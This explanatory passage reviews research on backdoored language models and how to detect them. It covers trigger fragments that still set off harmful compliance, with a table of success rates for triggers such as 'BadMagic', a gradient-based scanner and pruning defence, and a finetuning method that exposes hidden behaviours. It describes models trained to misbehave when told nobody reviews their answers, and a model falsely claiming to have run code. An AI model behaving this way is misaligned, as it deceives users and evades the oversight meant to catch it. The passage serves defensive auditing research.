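A search is easier if many different strings set off the same backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then replaced each trigger with fragments of it. The table shows the percentage of 50 harmful requests that succeeded.

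| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (original trigger) | 70 | 50 |
| agic | 52 | 12 |
| gic | 32 | 6 |
| Current year: 2024 (original trigger) | 66 | 58 |
| 2024 | 54 | 32 |

Many fragments worked, although some had little effect on Qwen. The comparison doesn't include the same requests with no added text, so some of the successes might have occurred even without the fragments.

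By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that strings resembling the trigger did not activate their model's backdoor. The training data may explain part of the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues included wrong passwords to teach their models a precise condition. A model trained only on examples with the full trigger gets less training signal for distinguishing "BadMagic" from "agic".

Li and colleagues' scanner, DeCNIP, looks for any string that gets the model to answer harmful requests, whether or not it is the original trigger. It starts with three exclamation marks and changes one token at a time, using gradients as GCG does. Li and colleagues observed that a trigger makes the model process a harmful request more like a harmless one, so the scanner looks for tokens that make the model's output probabilities on harmful requests resemble those on harmless requests. It then tests each candidate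 and keeps those that lead to harmful answers often enough.

DeCNIP weakens the neurons that respond most strongly to these strings. In tests on six models, this reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks by more than 95% relative to the original rate while changing only 0.1% of the neurons. This result doesn't show how often the scanner recovers the attacker's trigger. Finding such a string also doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because similar searches can find jailbreaks in models without backdoors.

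### Detecting a behavior without its trigger

An auditor may be able to detect a hidden behavior without finding a prompt that triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues tested a method based on how easily a model learns the behavior. They fine-tuned models on obvious examples of a suspected behavior but updated only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already had the behavior under some condition should need fewer adjustable weights to show it everywhere than a model without it.

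They first trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from controls without the hidden behavior. After fine-tuning with 5% of the weights, every model with a hidden behavior showed it more strongly than its control did.

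The method also worked on behaviors that nobody had deliberately planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each behavior and calculated

R = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them

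With 5% of the LoRA update's weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

A model learns nothing if the share of weights is too small, and the difference disappears if the share is too large. One behavior, doing only part of a task, was hard for all five Qwen3-8B models to learn, including the one that already had it. An auditor must also suspect a particular behavior to write the examples, although in another test the examples only had to be on a related topic. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

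Fast learning is only indirect evidence that some prompt produces a behavior. A model might learn the behavior quickly because it resembles something the model already does, even if no prompt produces it. Slow learning doesn't rule out such a prompt. The models that Greenblatt and colleagues locked from the start of training needed more demonstrations to unlock, but the right password would have worked immediately.
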